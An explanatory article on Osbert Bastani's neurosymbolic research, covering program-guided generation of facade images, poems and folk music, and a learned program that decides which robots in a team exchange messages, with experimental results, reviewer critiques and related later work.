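# Osbert Bastani on neurosymbolic models: program-structured generation and multi-agent communication

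## Why Bastani and his co-authors combine programs with neural networks

A neurosymbolic model combines neural networks with an explicit program or set of rules. Neural networks handle messy data such as photographs well, but they often miss exact patterns that run across a whole image or text. A short program can specify such a pattern exactly but is close to useless on a raw photograph. Osbert Bastani, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has co-written a series of papers that combine the two. In some, a program guides the generation of images, music and poems. In another, a program determines which agents in a team, such as robots, exchange messages.

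Bastani is an associate professor in Penn's Department of Computer and Information Science. He did his doctorate at Stanford under Alex Aiken and a postdoctoral year at MIT with Armando Solar-Lezama. The papers draw on both mentors' work. Solar-Lezama developed the idea of a program with holes, and Aiken co-developed the random search method that the communication paper adapts. Bastani's research group, trustML@Penn, uses ideas from programming languages to make machine learning more trustworthy, and machine learning to make programmers more productive. Halley Young led the papers on generation, and Jeevana Priya Inala and Yichen Yang led the one on communication.

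### Windows on a facade

In *Learning Neurosymbolic Generative Models via Program Synthesis*, Young, Bastani and Naik (2019) consider the task of filling in the missing part of a photograph of a building. A neural network can draw a convincing window and still fail to repeat it at regular intervals across the wall. This is partly because completion networks of the kind the authors tested do poorly far from the edges of the known part of the image.

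A loop has no such difficulty. Lay a grid over the image, and three short lines place eighteen windows, one in every second cell:

```
for i = 1 to 3
    for j = 1 to 6
        draw(2*i, 2*j, window)
```

Changing the 6 to 60 extends the pattern to sixty windows, spaced as evenly as before. But the loop doesn't specify what a window looks like. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, and no two windows in it produce exactly the same numbers, because the light, curtains and camera angle differ, so a rule that looked for exact copies would find none. According to Young and colleagues, this is why earlier methods that ran programs directly on data mostly used very simple data, such as repeated circles and polygons.

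Text and music pose the same problem. Each line of a machine-written poem may read well even when the poem fails to follow a rhyme scheme. Young, Du and Bastani (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Generative Models for Sequence Data with Relational Constraints*, give two reasons for writing the structure down explicitly. A model that is given the rhyme scheme has less to learn, which matters most when there are few examples. Users can also edit the rhyme scheme directly, which they couldn't usefully do by changing a network's internal numbers.

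### Programs, languages and sketches

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that fits given examples or maximizes a score. Given the examples 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, a synthesizer might return x + x. Traditional synthesis requires a fully correct program. Neural components make mistakes, so this requirement is too strict for programs that contain them. Bastani explains in *Research Statement* that the usual substitute is to maximize a quantity such as accuracy.

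A domain-specific language is a small programming language that limits which programs the search may consider, so choosing one means assuming something about the form of the answer. Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning by Program Synthesis*, give a small example in which an expression is a real number, the input x, or the sum of two expressions. This language includes x + x + 3 but not x × x, so a search confined to it will never find a program that squares x.

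A sketch narrows the search further. It is a program skeleton with holes for the synthesizer to fill. In an example from Solar-Lezama's *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, the programmer writes `t = x*??` and requires that t equal x + x, and the synthesizer replaces the hole with 2. Several holes together cover a family of expressions. For example, `i*?? + j*?? + ??` stands for every position that depends linearly on the loop counters i and j.

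The facade loop comes from a similar sketch, draw(a·i + b, a′·j + b′, ??). The search picks the whole numbers a, b, a′ and b′ and the number of repetitions. A small patch cut from the photograph fills the remaining hole, so the program can repeat a window without describing it.

### The neural parts

Two kinds of neural machinery recur in the papers. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder network, which compresses an example x into a short list of numbers z called a latent vector, and a decoder network, which turns z back into an example. The encoding is partly random: for each x the encoder gives a probability distribution q(z | x) over latent vectors. Training maximizes

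E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term, an average over latent vectors drawn from q, is high when the decoder reconstructs x well. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. This keeps the latent vectors close to a fixed distribution p(z), typically a bell curve. A VAE trained on handwritten digits can generate a new image of a digit by decoding a z drawn from p(z). Young and her co-authors also train VAEs whose output is a program.

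A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses attention to weigh its inputs. Suppose an agent receives messages from three teammates and the network scores their relevance at 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax raises the constant e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The agent then acts on the weighted sum of the messages. In this method, called soft attention, even the least relevant teammate keeps some weight, so all three must send their messages. Hard attention selects some inputs and gives the rest a weight of zero. If a rule selects the first two teammates, their weights rescale to 0.73 and 0.27, and the third does not need to send a message.

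### Why gradient descent cannot find the program

Networks of both kinds learn by gradient descent, which computes whether slightly increasing each of the network's adjustable numbers would raise or lower the error, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers it. This works only if the error changes smoothly. Programs change in discrete steps. A loop can draw three or four rows of windows on a facade, but not 3.1, and there is no halfway point between a command that repeats a shape and one that mirrors it.

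The cost of communication has the same defect. In *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, Inala, Yang and colleagues (2021) measure it by the communication degree, the number of messages an agent sends and receives in one step, and they minimize the largest degree in the team. If each agent contacts every teammate farther away than some distance d, raising d slightly usually removes nobody from anyone's list, so the count stays the same and its slope is zero. At certain values of d, a teammate does drop off a list and the count jumps. The slope therefore gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust d.

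Some methods get around this by softening the choice between program parts, as Chaudhuri describes in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey of the field. Such a method might treat a command as 80 percent loop and 20 percent reflection, and adjust the percentages by gradient descent. The blend is not a program in the original language, so a further step has to turn it into one.

In their work on facades, Young and colleagues rejected reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, because programs that capture a building's structure are too rare among all possible programs for the approach to scale. Inala and colleagues found that it performed poorly when agents had to choose whom to contact, because the number of possible choices is so large.

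Search is practical only when the language is small. Young and colleagues lay a 15-by-15 grid over a facade, which allows fewer than 100,000 distinct loops of the form above, so a computer can try them all. But there are billions of pairs of loops, so Young and colleagues build a program greedily, at each step adding the loop and image patch that most improve the score. For poems and music, Young, Du and Bastani use a constraint solver, a general tool for finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The communication paper uses a random search that makes small changes to a program and tends to keep those that raise its score.

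All three search procedures depend on a language that the researchers designed by hand. Chaudhuri notes that large language models can now propose whole program structures step by step, in the best case with no explicit search. None of the three papers used them this way.

### One recipe, two uses

In both lines of work, Bastani and his co-authors choose a small language suited to the problem: loops over a grid for facades, relations such as "rhymes with" for poems, and rules for picking a teammate for communication. They then search for a program in that language. Neural networks trained by gradient descent supply whatever the program leaves out, such as the wall around the windows or the move an agent makes after receiving its messages.

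In the generative work, the search for a program runs separately on every training example. Young and colleagues write this in their 2022 paper as c = A(x), where the synthesis algorithm A takes an example x and returns a program c. They then train two models, one that produces programs, p(c), and one that produces an example to fit a given program, p(x | c). To generate something new, they sample a program from the first model and pass it to the second. Because each program comes from a single example, a poor one spoils only one training pair.

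In the communication work, Inala and colleagues first train a transformer with soft attention, in which every agent receives messages from every other. They then search for a single program, shared by all the agents, that leads to nearly the same actions with far fewer messages. Finally, they retrain the transformer with the program's hard attention. A bad program would misdirect the whole team at every step, so the result of this one search matters much more. The benefit is that the program is a handful of rules short enough for a person to read.

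Chaudhuri calls this order of work, network first and program second, distillation. Bastani had already used it in VIPER, a 2018 method he developed with Yewen Pu and Solar-Lezama, which Chaudhuri counts among the field's first two examples. According to Bastani's research statement, that project produced a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests) that plays a toy version of the video game Pong and that he and his co-authors could prove correct.

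### Where the approach comes from

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) gave sketching its general form. A programmer writes the outline of an efficient program, with holes in it, and a slower, plainly correct version. Two solvers then take turns. One proposes values for the holes that give the right answer on the inputs tried so far, and the other looks for an input on which the completed program still fails and adds it to the list. In about an hour, the system filled in the hardest part of an implementation of AES, a standard encryption method.

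An encryption routine has an exact specification, and a photograph has none. Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum took up that difficulty in 2015. They gave their synthesizer only noisy observations and asked for the shortest total description: the length of the program, plus the length of its inputs, plus the errors that remained. On 23 visual puzzles, programs inferred from six example images classified new images more accurately on average than a neural network trained on 2,000. The comparison flatters the programs somewhat, because a separate parser had already turned each image into a list of shapes. (The authors controlled for this by training a conventional classifier on features of the same parsed shapes, and the programs beat that too.)

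In *Learning to Infer Graphics Programs from Hand-Drawn Images*, Ellis, Ritchie and Tenenbaum (2017) replaced the parser with a neural network that finds the circles, rectangles and lines in a hand-drawn diagram. A synthesizer then searches for a compact program that draws them. It reduced one diagram of sixteen rectangles to three lines of code with two nested loops. The network's first guess at the shapes was exactly right for 63 of 100 hand drawings. The program search reached a one-hour limit on 27 percent of the drawings, and a second model trained to guide the search cut that figure to 2 percent. A published version followed in 2018, with Solar-Lezama as an additional author.

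That system discards the pixels before synthesis begins. Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues (2018), in *HOUDINI*, kept perception inside the program by using neural networks as its building blocks. A symbolic search proposes how to connect the networks, and gradient descent tunes their weights. Valkov and colleagues argue that the two methods complement each other, because one step of the search can change the program's structure drastically, while gradient descent is good at fine adjustment. Given a grid of speed-limit signs and the task of finding the lowest-cost route across it, HOUDINI found a program structured like a textbook shortest-path algorithm, with one network to read the signs and another to approximate the update step.

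Young, Bastani and Naik call HOUDINI the closest work to their own, but note that it learns from labelled answers and is designed to reuse skills from one task to the next. Their method has to find structure in unlabelled images, and its purpose is to generate images.

Ellis and colleagues said in 2015 that synthesized programs generalize from little data and that people can read them. In the research statement, Bastani makes the stronger claim that programs that control agents generalize more robustly than end-to-end neural networks to out-of-distribution cases, meaning cases unlike those seen in training. He also says these programs are easier to interpret.

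## Generating images, music and poems from an inferred program

Photographs of facades aren't labeled with program loops, and few poems are labeled with their rhyme schemes, so Bastani and his co-authors had to recover the structure from the training examples.

### Fitting loops to a picture

In the 2019 paper, Young and colleagues build each program from the grid loops described earlier. Each loop draws one patch in the cells (a·i + b, a′·j + b′), and the patch must be a cell taken from the image. This restriction leaves only 225 candidates on a 15-by-15 grid, though a blend of two similar windows might fit slightly better.

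To choose the loops, the algorithm first works out which cells look alike. It compares the colours in each pair of cells and counts the distinctive visual features that match. If the two cells are close enough, the pair gets a 1 in a table called B(x), and otherwise a 0. A program P has a table of its own, B(P), with a 1 wherever a single loop draws in both cells of a pair. The score compares the two tables:

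score = (pairs with a 1 in both tables) + λ · (pairs with a 0 in both tables)

The researchers choose the weight λ, and a small example shows how much that choice matters. A 4-by-4 grid has identical windows at (2,2), (2,4), (4,2) and (4,4), and twelve wall patches that all differ. The 16 cells form 256 ordered pairs, including each cell paired with itself. B(x) has 228 zeros and 28 ones, of which 16 are for pairs of windows and 12 are for wall patches paired with themselves.

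The correct loop draws a window at (2i, 2j) for i and j from 1 to 2. It matches the 16 ones for the windows and all 228 zeros, so it scores 16 + 228λ. A loop that draws a window in every cell has a table full of ones, so it matches all 28 ones and none of the zeros, and scores 28. The correct loop scores higher only if λ is more than 12/228, or about 0.053.

Finding the best program is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Young and colleagues prove that when λ = 0, the program from their greedy search scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible score. In the example, however, covering the whole wall with windows gets the top score when λ = 0, and the correct loop scores 16, below the guaranteed minimum of 17.7. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that the search finds the right structure. Young and colleagues have no guarantee for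 other values of λ, though they report that the greedy search works well in practice.

The score also can't by itself rank a window above a piece of wall as the patch, because the paper defines the score only by where the loops draw.

### Splitting the training in two

To generate an image, the model draws a latent vector z, decodes it into a program P, and completes P into an image x. The probability of x is a sum over every program that could have produced it:

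p(x) = Σ p(x | P) · p(P)

There are far too many programs to add up. But no term in the sum is negative, so keeping only the term for the synthesized program Pₓ gives a lower bound. Applying the usual VAE bound to p(Pₓ) then gives the objective that Young and colleagues reach by a longer route:

log p(x) ≥ log p_θ(x | Pₓ) + E[log p_φ(Pₓ | z)] − KL(q(z | Pₓ) ‖ p(z))

The parameters θ of the image network appear only in the first term, and those of the program network appear only in the other two, which are exactly the objective of a VAE trained on programs. The two networks can therefore be trained separately. The drawback is that training does not account for other programs that describe the image equally well.

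The program VAE represents each loop as 13 numbers, six for the loop and seven for a compressed version of its patch. The system runs the program to produce the structure rendering, an image with the repeated patches in place and the rest still to fill in. The image network takes this rendering as input, rather than the program itself. Young and colleagues tried three networks for completing the image. A variational encoder-decoder compresses the rendering into a latent vector and decodes that into a full image. CycleGAN learns to turn one collection of images into another without needing matched pairs. GLCIC is designed for image completion.

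To complete a partial photograph, the system must also extend the program for the visible part to the whole image. During training, the synthesizer finds one program for the visible part of each image and another for the whole image, and a small network learns to predict the second from the first. Given a new partial image, the system synthesizes a program for the visible part, uses the small network to extend it to the whole facade, and renders the extended program onto the partial image. The completion network then fills in the gaps. The extension can do more than continue the visible pattern. In one of the paper's examples, the windows stop above the bottom part of the building, and the completed image reproduces this.

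### Results on digits and facades

Young and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. They generated the first, which has 10,000 training images and 500 test images, from their own loops. Each loop repeats a coloured handwritten digit on a 9-by-9 grid, and the handwriting changes at every repetition. The second dataset has 1,755 training photographs and 100 test photographs of facades.

The facade dataset was too small for generating images from scratch, so that experiment used only the digits. The main measure was Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The program-guided CycleGAN scored 85.5, against 258.7 for SpatialGAN, an earlier network. This comparison favors the new method, because SpatialGAN was designed for textures with a single repeating pattern and the CycleGAN included a pretrained network. A plain VAE with the same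 architecture was a closer match for the encoder-decoder. The encoder-decoder's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives the test images a higher probability, was 59,415, only 1.6 percent below the VAE's 60,368.

The completion experiments are a fairer test, because each network ran both with and without the program.

| Completion network | Digits, with program | Digits, without | Facades, with program | Facades, without |
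|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLCIC (Fréchet distance) | 106.8 | 163.7 | 141.8 | 195.9 |
| CycleGAN (Fréchet distance) | 91.8 | 218.7 | 124.4 | 251.4 |
| Encoder-decoder (negative log-likelihood) | 44,570 | 52,443 | 8,755 | 8,636 |

The program helped in five of the six cases. The exception was the encoder-decoder on facades, where Young and colleagues believe neither version learned any meaningful structure. They also say the baselines did badly on facades largely because the dataset is small. The gap persists on the larger set of digits, but those images came from the kind of loop the synthesizer looks for, so the facades are the more informative test, though 100 test images give only a rough estimate of Fréchet distance.

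The authors consider the simplicity of the language the most important limit. The language has no if-statements. It also assumes an evenly spaced grid, but a photograph taken at an angle distorts the pattern.

### Rhyme schemes and repeated measures

Lines of a poem can rhyme or share a metre without looking alike, so a loop that redraws a patch can't capture how they are related. Young and colleagues (2022) replace the loops with relations. A few lines of each poem serve as prototypes, and every line links to exactly one of them. Each link is labelled with the relations that hold, which can be the same end rhyme, the same metre, or both. A ten-line poem needs only ten links, compared with 45 to cover every pair. For music, they link measures instead of lines and define 20 relations, such as having the same rhythm or starting with the same pitches.

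The solver Z3 chooses the prototypes and the links. The distance between two lines is 1 divided by the number of relations they share. Z3 searches for the arrangement in which lines are close to their prototype and to other lines with the same prototype, while the prototypes are far apart. Given enough time, it always finds the best arrangement, whereas the greedy search for facades may not. Every poem took less than two minutes. For a handful of songs, Z3 ran out of time and returned a solution close to the best one.

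A second network learns to generate new arrangements. It represents each arrangement as a sequence of numbers, one per line. Each number is how many lines back a line with the same prototype appears, or 0 if the prototype is new. An ABAB rhyme scheme becomes 0, 0, 2, 2.

Young and colleagues give three ways of writing a poem or song that fits the arrangement:

- **Constrained sampling** takes a pretrained model and blocks or rejects choices that break a relation. For poems, the model is BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. It starts from the rhyming word and works backwards, matching the syllable count of each word in the prototype.
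- **Constraint-aware embeddings** use a graph network, which passes information along the links, to produce all the measures at once. Its training penalizes broken relations but doesn't rule them out.
- **Combinatorial optimization** hands the choice to the solver. In music it picks the notes, with extra rules from music theory. In poems GPT-2 writes each line except the last word, and the solver picks that.

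### Results on folk songs and poems

The music experiments used 2,223 folk songs for training and 555 for testing. The graph network did best. Two simplified versions of the method (ablations) tested how much synthesis contributed. One replaced Z3 with a greedy search, and the other dropped synthesis and gave the model every relation between every pair of measures.

| Version | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Graph detector loss (higher is better) | Random forest accuracy (lower is better) |
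|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 synthesis | 32.7 | 0.63 | 79% |
| Greedy synthesis | 40.5 | 0.50 | 88% |
| No synthesis | 42.1 | 0.42 | 89% |
| Attention-RNN (baseline) | 39.9 | 0.47 | 88% |

The last two columns come from classifiers that try to tell generated songs from human ones by their structure. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69 and an accuracy of 50 percent, so even the best songs were easy to tell apart from human ones. Without Z3, the method loses its advantage in Fréchet distance over the best baseline. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the quality of the synthesized program matters, although the scores have no error bars. The sampling method also matters. According to the paper's text, combinatorial optimization gives music good high-level structure, but in the table that version has a loss of 0.43 and an accuracy of 91 percent, among the worst results.

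The structure scores are problematic because they depend on a representation that Young and colleagues' model, unlike the baselines, learned to generate. To compute the scores, they run their own synthesis algorithm on each song and feed the resulting prototypes and relations to the classifiers. The scores don't reward other kinds of good structure. The Fréchet distance isn't fully independent either, because it relies on a pretrained music model, MusicVAE, that also supplies the graph network's embeddings.

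Human readers are a better check. Bastani and his coauthors trained on 2,700 ten-line poems and asked 50 people to rate poems from four sources from 1 to 5. The poems from constrained sampling averaged 3.66, against 3.30 for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Readers rated them higher for being obviously poems (3.81 against 2.90) and for rhyme and metre (3.59 against 3.12), but lower for coherence (3.59 against 3.91).

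The paper attributes the gap in coherence to BERT, which generates weaker text than GPT-2. Fine-tuned BERT averaged 2.28 without the constraints and scored much higher with them. The study covered only twelve poems, three from each source, so its results are weak evidence about the methods in general.

### Editing the structure

To edit a poem or song, a user changes its relations and reruns only the second step. In one example, the user links the last two lines of a poem to the same prototype as the two lines before them, and the system writes a version with the new rhyme scheme. In another, the user keeps a song's prototype measures and changes how the other measures relate to them. Young and colleagues show that such edits are possible, but their readers rated only finished poems, so the study didn't test how useful people find the editing.

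Editing also works only for relations the researchers have defined. Their music model has no relation for chord progressions, and a competing network produced more realistic progressions.

Later sequence models, described in *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), offer firmer guarantees because they provably satisfy logical rules at every step. A user can change the rules after training. In one experiment, the model generates sequences of game images that obey the rules of the game. However, a person supplies these rules, while the 2022 method infers the relations from examples and learns which combinations are typical.

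### What current generators still get wrong

GLCIC dates from 2017 and GPT-2 from 2019, so the experiments above measure what a program added to the networks of that time. Current image generators produce far more convincing images but still struggle with exact structure. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) tested five of them on architectural styles and forms, and none got more than 52 percent of the images right, though the sample was small. *NumBench* (2026) found that when given a prompt such as "generate 51 raccoons", generators often draw far fewer objects than requested. Of the layouts the benchmark used to guide them, grids helped most.

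Writing code to draw the picture works better on such tasks. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) has 801 deliberately hard prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every hard requirement on 23.9 percent of the tasks it was scored on. GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures with code, did so on 40.5 percent. Its pictures scored lower on aesthetics, at 4.61 out of 10 against 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro.

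Hu and colleagues attribute that advantage to better reasoning, which may explain much of it. When they had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts for the image generator GPT-Image-2.5, the generator's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. Sol scored only slightly higher, 37.5, when it wrote drawing code itself. The gap was much larger on spatial and 3D tasks, where code scored 28.2 and rewritten prompts scored 12.5. Code seems to help most when a picture needs exact geometry, as a picture of a facade does.

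The closest modern relative of the 2019 method is *CoCo* (Li, Qing and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to write code, runs the code to get a draft image, and then refines the draft. The draft serves the same purpose as the structure rendering, but a language model writes the code from the user's prompt instead of searching through a small hand-made language. On a benchmark of charts, diagrams and tables, CoCo scored 73.5 percent, against 4.7 percent for the model it started from and 49.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Image. Some of that gain reflects familiarity with similar material, because Li and colleagues also trained on a collection of charts from the project that produced the benchmark. CoCo's lead over GPT-Image was largest on charts, and it trailed GPT-Image on puzzles, science images and tables.

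Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated over 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight language models and found that the models could produce many rhymes but kept reusing a few. Explicit rules still help in languages with less training data. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) paired language models with a program that checks the sounds of Modern Greek, and the share of valid poems rose from under 4 percent to 73.1 percent.

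The need for a program is least clear in music. *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?* (2026) reports that models that could see only a short stretch of a piece almost never repeated a passage. The best model with a longer view reached a repetition rate of 0.41, compared with about 0.50 in real music. But repetition is only one part of musical form. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), there is still no widely adopted test of how a piece develops over several minutes, so researchers can only partly measure whether an explicit plan improves that development.

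## Learning a program that decides which agents communicate

In the communication paper by Inala and colleagues, a program decides at every step of a team's work which teammates each agent asks for a message, whereas a program in the generative papers describes the structure of one image, poem or song.

The paper's main example has two groups of robots that start on opposite sides of an open area and have to swap places. Each robot can see roughly where the others are, but not where they are going. To avoid collisions, it only needs to hear from its nearest neighbour in its own group and from some robot in the oncoming group.

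### What the team has to optimize

All the agents follow the same policy, written π. At each step an agent requests messages from some teammates, receives them and chooses an action. Inala and colleagues look for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)] − λ · E[Σ maxᵢ deg(i; cₜ)]

The first term is the expected total reward over the time steps t. The reward r depends on the agents' states s and actions a, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the second term, cₜ records which agents send messages to which others, and deg(i; cₜ) is the communication degree of agent i. This term uses only the largest degree in the team, and the weight λ sets how much reward is worth giving up to lower that degree.

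Penalizing the largest degree has a different effect from penalizing the total number of messages. Suppose ten agents each receive one message. If they communicate in a ring, every agent sends one message and receives one, so the largest degree is 2. If one agent sends messages to the other nine and receives one from one of them, the total is still ten, but the largest degree is 10. A robot with a slow radio could handle two messages but might fail with ten.

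Soft attention gives every teammate some weight, so each agent in a team of 20 sends 19 messages and receives 19 at every step, for a degree of 38, the maximum possible. A common remedy is to let agents contact only their nearest neighbours, but the teammate an agent most needs to hear from may be farther away, directly in its path.

### Training the network, then finding the program

Inala and colleagues first train a transformer to maximize the reward, with no penalty for sending messages, using 10,000 simulated runs. They assume that the equations for the agents' motion and reward are known and differentiable, so they can compute how the network's weights affect the outcome of a run and adjust them by gradient descent. The trained network produces a message for every pair of agents and an attention weight for each message.

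The search for a program then uses the transformer as a teacher. A program P consists of K rules, each of which picks one teammate, and its score is

score(P) = −E[Σ ‖aₜ − aₜᴾ‖₁] − λ̃ · E[Σ maxᵢ deg(i; cₜᴾ)]

Here aₜ are the transformer's actions with all the messages, and aₜᴾ are its actions with only the messages that P selects. The first term sums the differences between them, and the second penalizes the largest degree, weighted by λ̃. Since K rules already fix how many messages each agent receives, the second term mainly penalizes programs that make one agent send to many others.

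The search uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to make small random changes to a program. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from programs that no single small change can improve. Inala and colleagues run the search for 10,000 steps. To reduce the computation per step, they score every candidate on situations from 300 previously recorded runs of the transformer instead of running new simulations.

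A team that followed the program would gradually end up in situations that differ from the recorded ones, and the score doesn't measure how well the program does there. Inala and colleagues accept this shortcut because the finished policies performed well.

Next, the program's hard attention replaces the transformer's soft attention. The network was not trained to act on so few messages, so Inala and colleagues retrain it for another 1,000 runs with the program in place. They call the combination a neurosymbolic transformer.

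### The rule language

Each rule takes one of two forms:

```
R ::= argmax(map(F, filter(B, l)))  |  random(filter(B, l))
B ::= ⟨β, φ⟩ ≥ 0  |  B and B  |  B or B
F ::= ⟨β, φ⟩
```

The list l contains what the agent can observe about each teammate. `filter` keeps the teammates that meet the condition B. A rule then either gives each remaining teammate a score F with `map` and picks the highest with `argmax`, or picks one uniformly at random with `random`. The features φ include a teammate's relative position, distance and angle, and ⟨β, φ⟩ is a weighted sum of them whose weights β the search has to find. In one version, φ also includes products of the agent's coordinates and the teammate's, which let a rule test whether a teammate lies in the direction of the agent's goal.

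For the two groups that swap sides, the search found this program:

```
argmax(map(-d, filter(θ ≥ -1.85, l)))
random(filter(d ≥ 3.41, l))
```

Here d is the distance to a teammate and θ is the teammate's angle in radians. The `argmax` rule ignores teammates in a wedge of about 74 degrees and picks the nearest of the rest. The `random` rule picks any teammate at least 3.41 units away, which at the start of the task means someone in the other group. The language has no term for a group, so the rule has to use distance to identify the other group, and this works only while the groups are well apart.

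A reviewer of the paper by Inala and colleagues called the rules "very ad hoc" and thought it misleading to describe two of them as a program. The complaint is partly fair, because the researchers chose the two forms a rule can take and the resulting programs are short. But the reviewer was wrong to describe the rules as manually picked, since the search selected their conditions and numbers.

### Why random choice matters

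Suppose ten agents each need a message from any one of ten others. They all run the same program, and the other group looks much the same to each of them, so a deterministic rule may lead all ten to contact the same agent, which then has to send ten messages.

If each agent instead picks at random, each of the ten others receives one request on average. A given agent has about a 1.3 percent chance of getting four or more, but the objective depends on the busiest agent, and the chance that at least one of the ten gets four or more is about 13 percent. On average, the busiest agent gets 2.7 requests. A central scheduler could reduce that to one, but it would need to communicate with every agent, while random choice gets most of the benefit without coordination.

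### Experiments on three tasks

Inala and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In random-cross, up to four groups of agents start on different sides of an area and head for the opposite side. Each group is present with probability 0.33, so the agents have to find out whether another group is coming the other way. In random-grid, three groups start in a row, and each has to reach a neighbouring cell of a 3-by-3 grid. In unlabeled goals, the agents have to divide an equal number of unassigned goals among themselves. This task allows two rounds of messages per step, with a separate program for each round.

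The comparisons included the full transformer and two simpler ways to cut its messages. One lets each agent receive messages only from its nearest neighbours. The other, hard attention without a program, keeps only the messages with the largest attention weights. Every method except the full transformer had the same limit on messages received. The paper reports averages over 20 random seeds.

On random-cross and random-grid, the neurosymbolic transformer's loss (the negative of its reward) was close to the full transformer's, and its largest degree was the lowest of all the methods. The nearest-neighbour policy did worse. When only one group was present in random-cross, the policy's agents could have gone straight to their goals, but they always took the long route because they couldn't learn from their neighbours that the way was clear. With the method that keeps the largest attention weights,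 many agents chose the same few teammates, which then had to send many messages.

The result on unlabeled goals was weaker. The loss was slightly higher than the full transformer's. Learning whom to contact spread the messages more evenly than the nearest-neighbour policy's simple distance rule, with a lower maximum degree, but the loss was about the same. Communication clearly helped, since a team without it had a much higher loss of 4.13.

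Another reviewer of the paper by Inala and colleagues noted that many of the error bars overlap, which makes small differences in loss hard to interpret. The main evidence for the method is therefore its lower degree.

### What each part contributes

Without retraining, the program performed poorly in terms of loss. The network needs time to adapt to the smaller set of messages.

As expected, removing `random` from the language left the loss about the same on random-cross and random-grid, but some agents had to send more messages. On unlabeled goals, the deterministic program had a lower degree and a higher loss. Inala and colleagues suspect that its rules didn't distinguish between teammates well enough for agents to gather the information the task requires.

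Inala and colleagues also replaced the program with a decision tree. They computed a good assignment of messages for the whole team at each recorded step and trained the tree to reproduce it. The trees had a high communication degree on all three tasks, which the researchers take as evidence that a communication policy needs operations on whole lists of teammates, such as "the nearest of those ahead".

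A reviewer argued that choosing whom to contact is a reinforcement-learning problem, and Inala and colleagues tested that approach in the published paper. In a team of ten, each agent has 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of teammates to contact, so the team as a whole has 2⁹⁰ possible combinations, more than 10²⁷. They tried several settings, including one that started from the trained transformer. The version with the lowest loss had a very high degree, and the one with the lowest degree had a very high loss.

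In the last test, every link between two agents in random-grid had a 50 percent chance of failing. The program again came close to the transformer's loss with a lower degree, but the best program had four rules, whereas two had been enough before. The extra rules make sense because an agent that asks two different teammates has a 25 percent chance of hearing from neither, and asking four cuts that to about 6 percent.

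### Where the method stops

The program can choose between teammates only if it has information about them before they send anything. Inala and colleagues assume that each agent can observe the relative positions of all the others, with some noise, through a camera or a laser scanner. A reviewer considered this a very strong assumption for a method meant to save bandwidth. Inala and colleagues suggest using a teammate's last message or last known position when it is out of sight, but they don't test this. The communication degree leaves out the requests, which would use some bandwidth on a real radio.

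The program determines which agents send messages, and a neural network generates the content of those messages. Someone who reads the program's rules can see that a robot contacted a distant teammate, but not what the robot learned. Inala and colleagues list understanding the messages better as future work.

All three tasks simulate movement in two dimensions, and the researchers know the equations of motion exactly. The conference accepted the paper by Inala and colleagues, but the meta-review recommended evidence from a broader range of problems. Tasks where distance and direction are poor predictors of which agents have useful information would be a harder test of the rule language.

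### Later work on robot teams

Most recent research on sparse communication uses other methods. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) discusses the neurosymbolic transformer as a way to make coordination easier to inspect, but includes no experiments on it. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear how well the program search would perform against newer methods.

Several of those methods learn a sparse graph with neural networks. *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (2024) introduces CommFormer, which replaces the yes-or-no choice of each link with a continuous one so that gradient descent can train the graph and the network together. In most of its experiments the graph then stays fixed, whereas a program picks new partners as the agents move. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns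 a probability distribution over possible messages, which gives a new sparse graph at each iteration. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an overview of the field, also describes explicit limits on how many messages an agent may send or receive.

These methods weaken the argument that sparse communication requires a program. As Inala and colleagues say, gradient descent can't minimize the largest degree directly, but it can learn sparse graphs through a substitute such as CommFormer's limit on the number of links. That limit alone doesn't prevent one agent from having most of the links.

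*Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions* (Soudijani and Dimitrova, 2025) presents a method that needs less information about teammates. At any moment, only K of a team's N robots may exchange exact information. The communication policy chooses those K based on public information, such as which region each robot is in, and the other robots have to estimate what they can't see. The method computes the communication and action policies together, so that the robots' actions depend as little as possible on messages they aren't allowed to send. It works on finite-state models, and the robots still have to share the public information.

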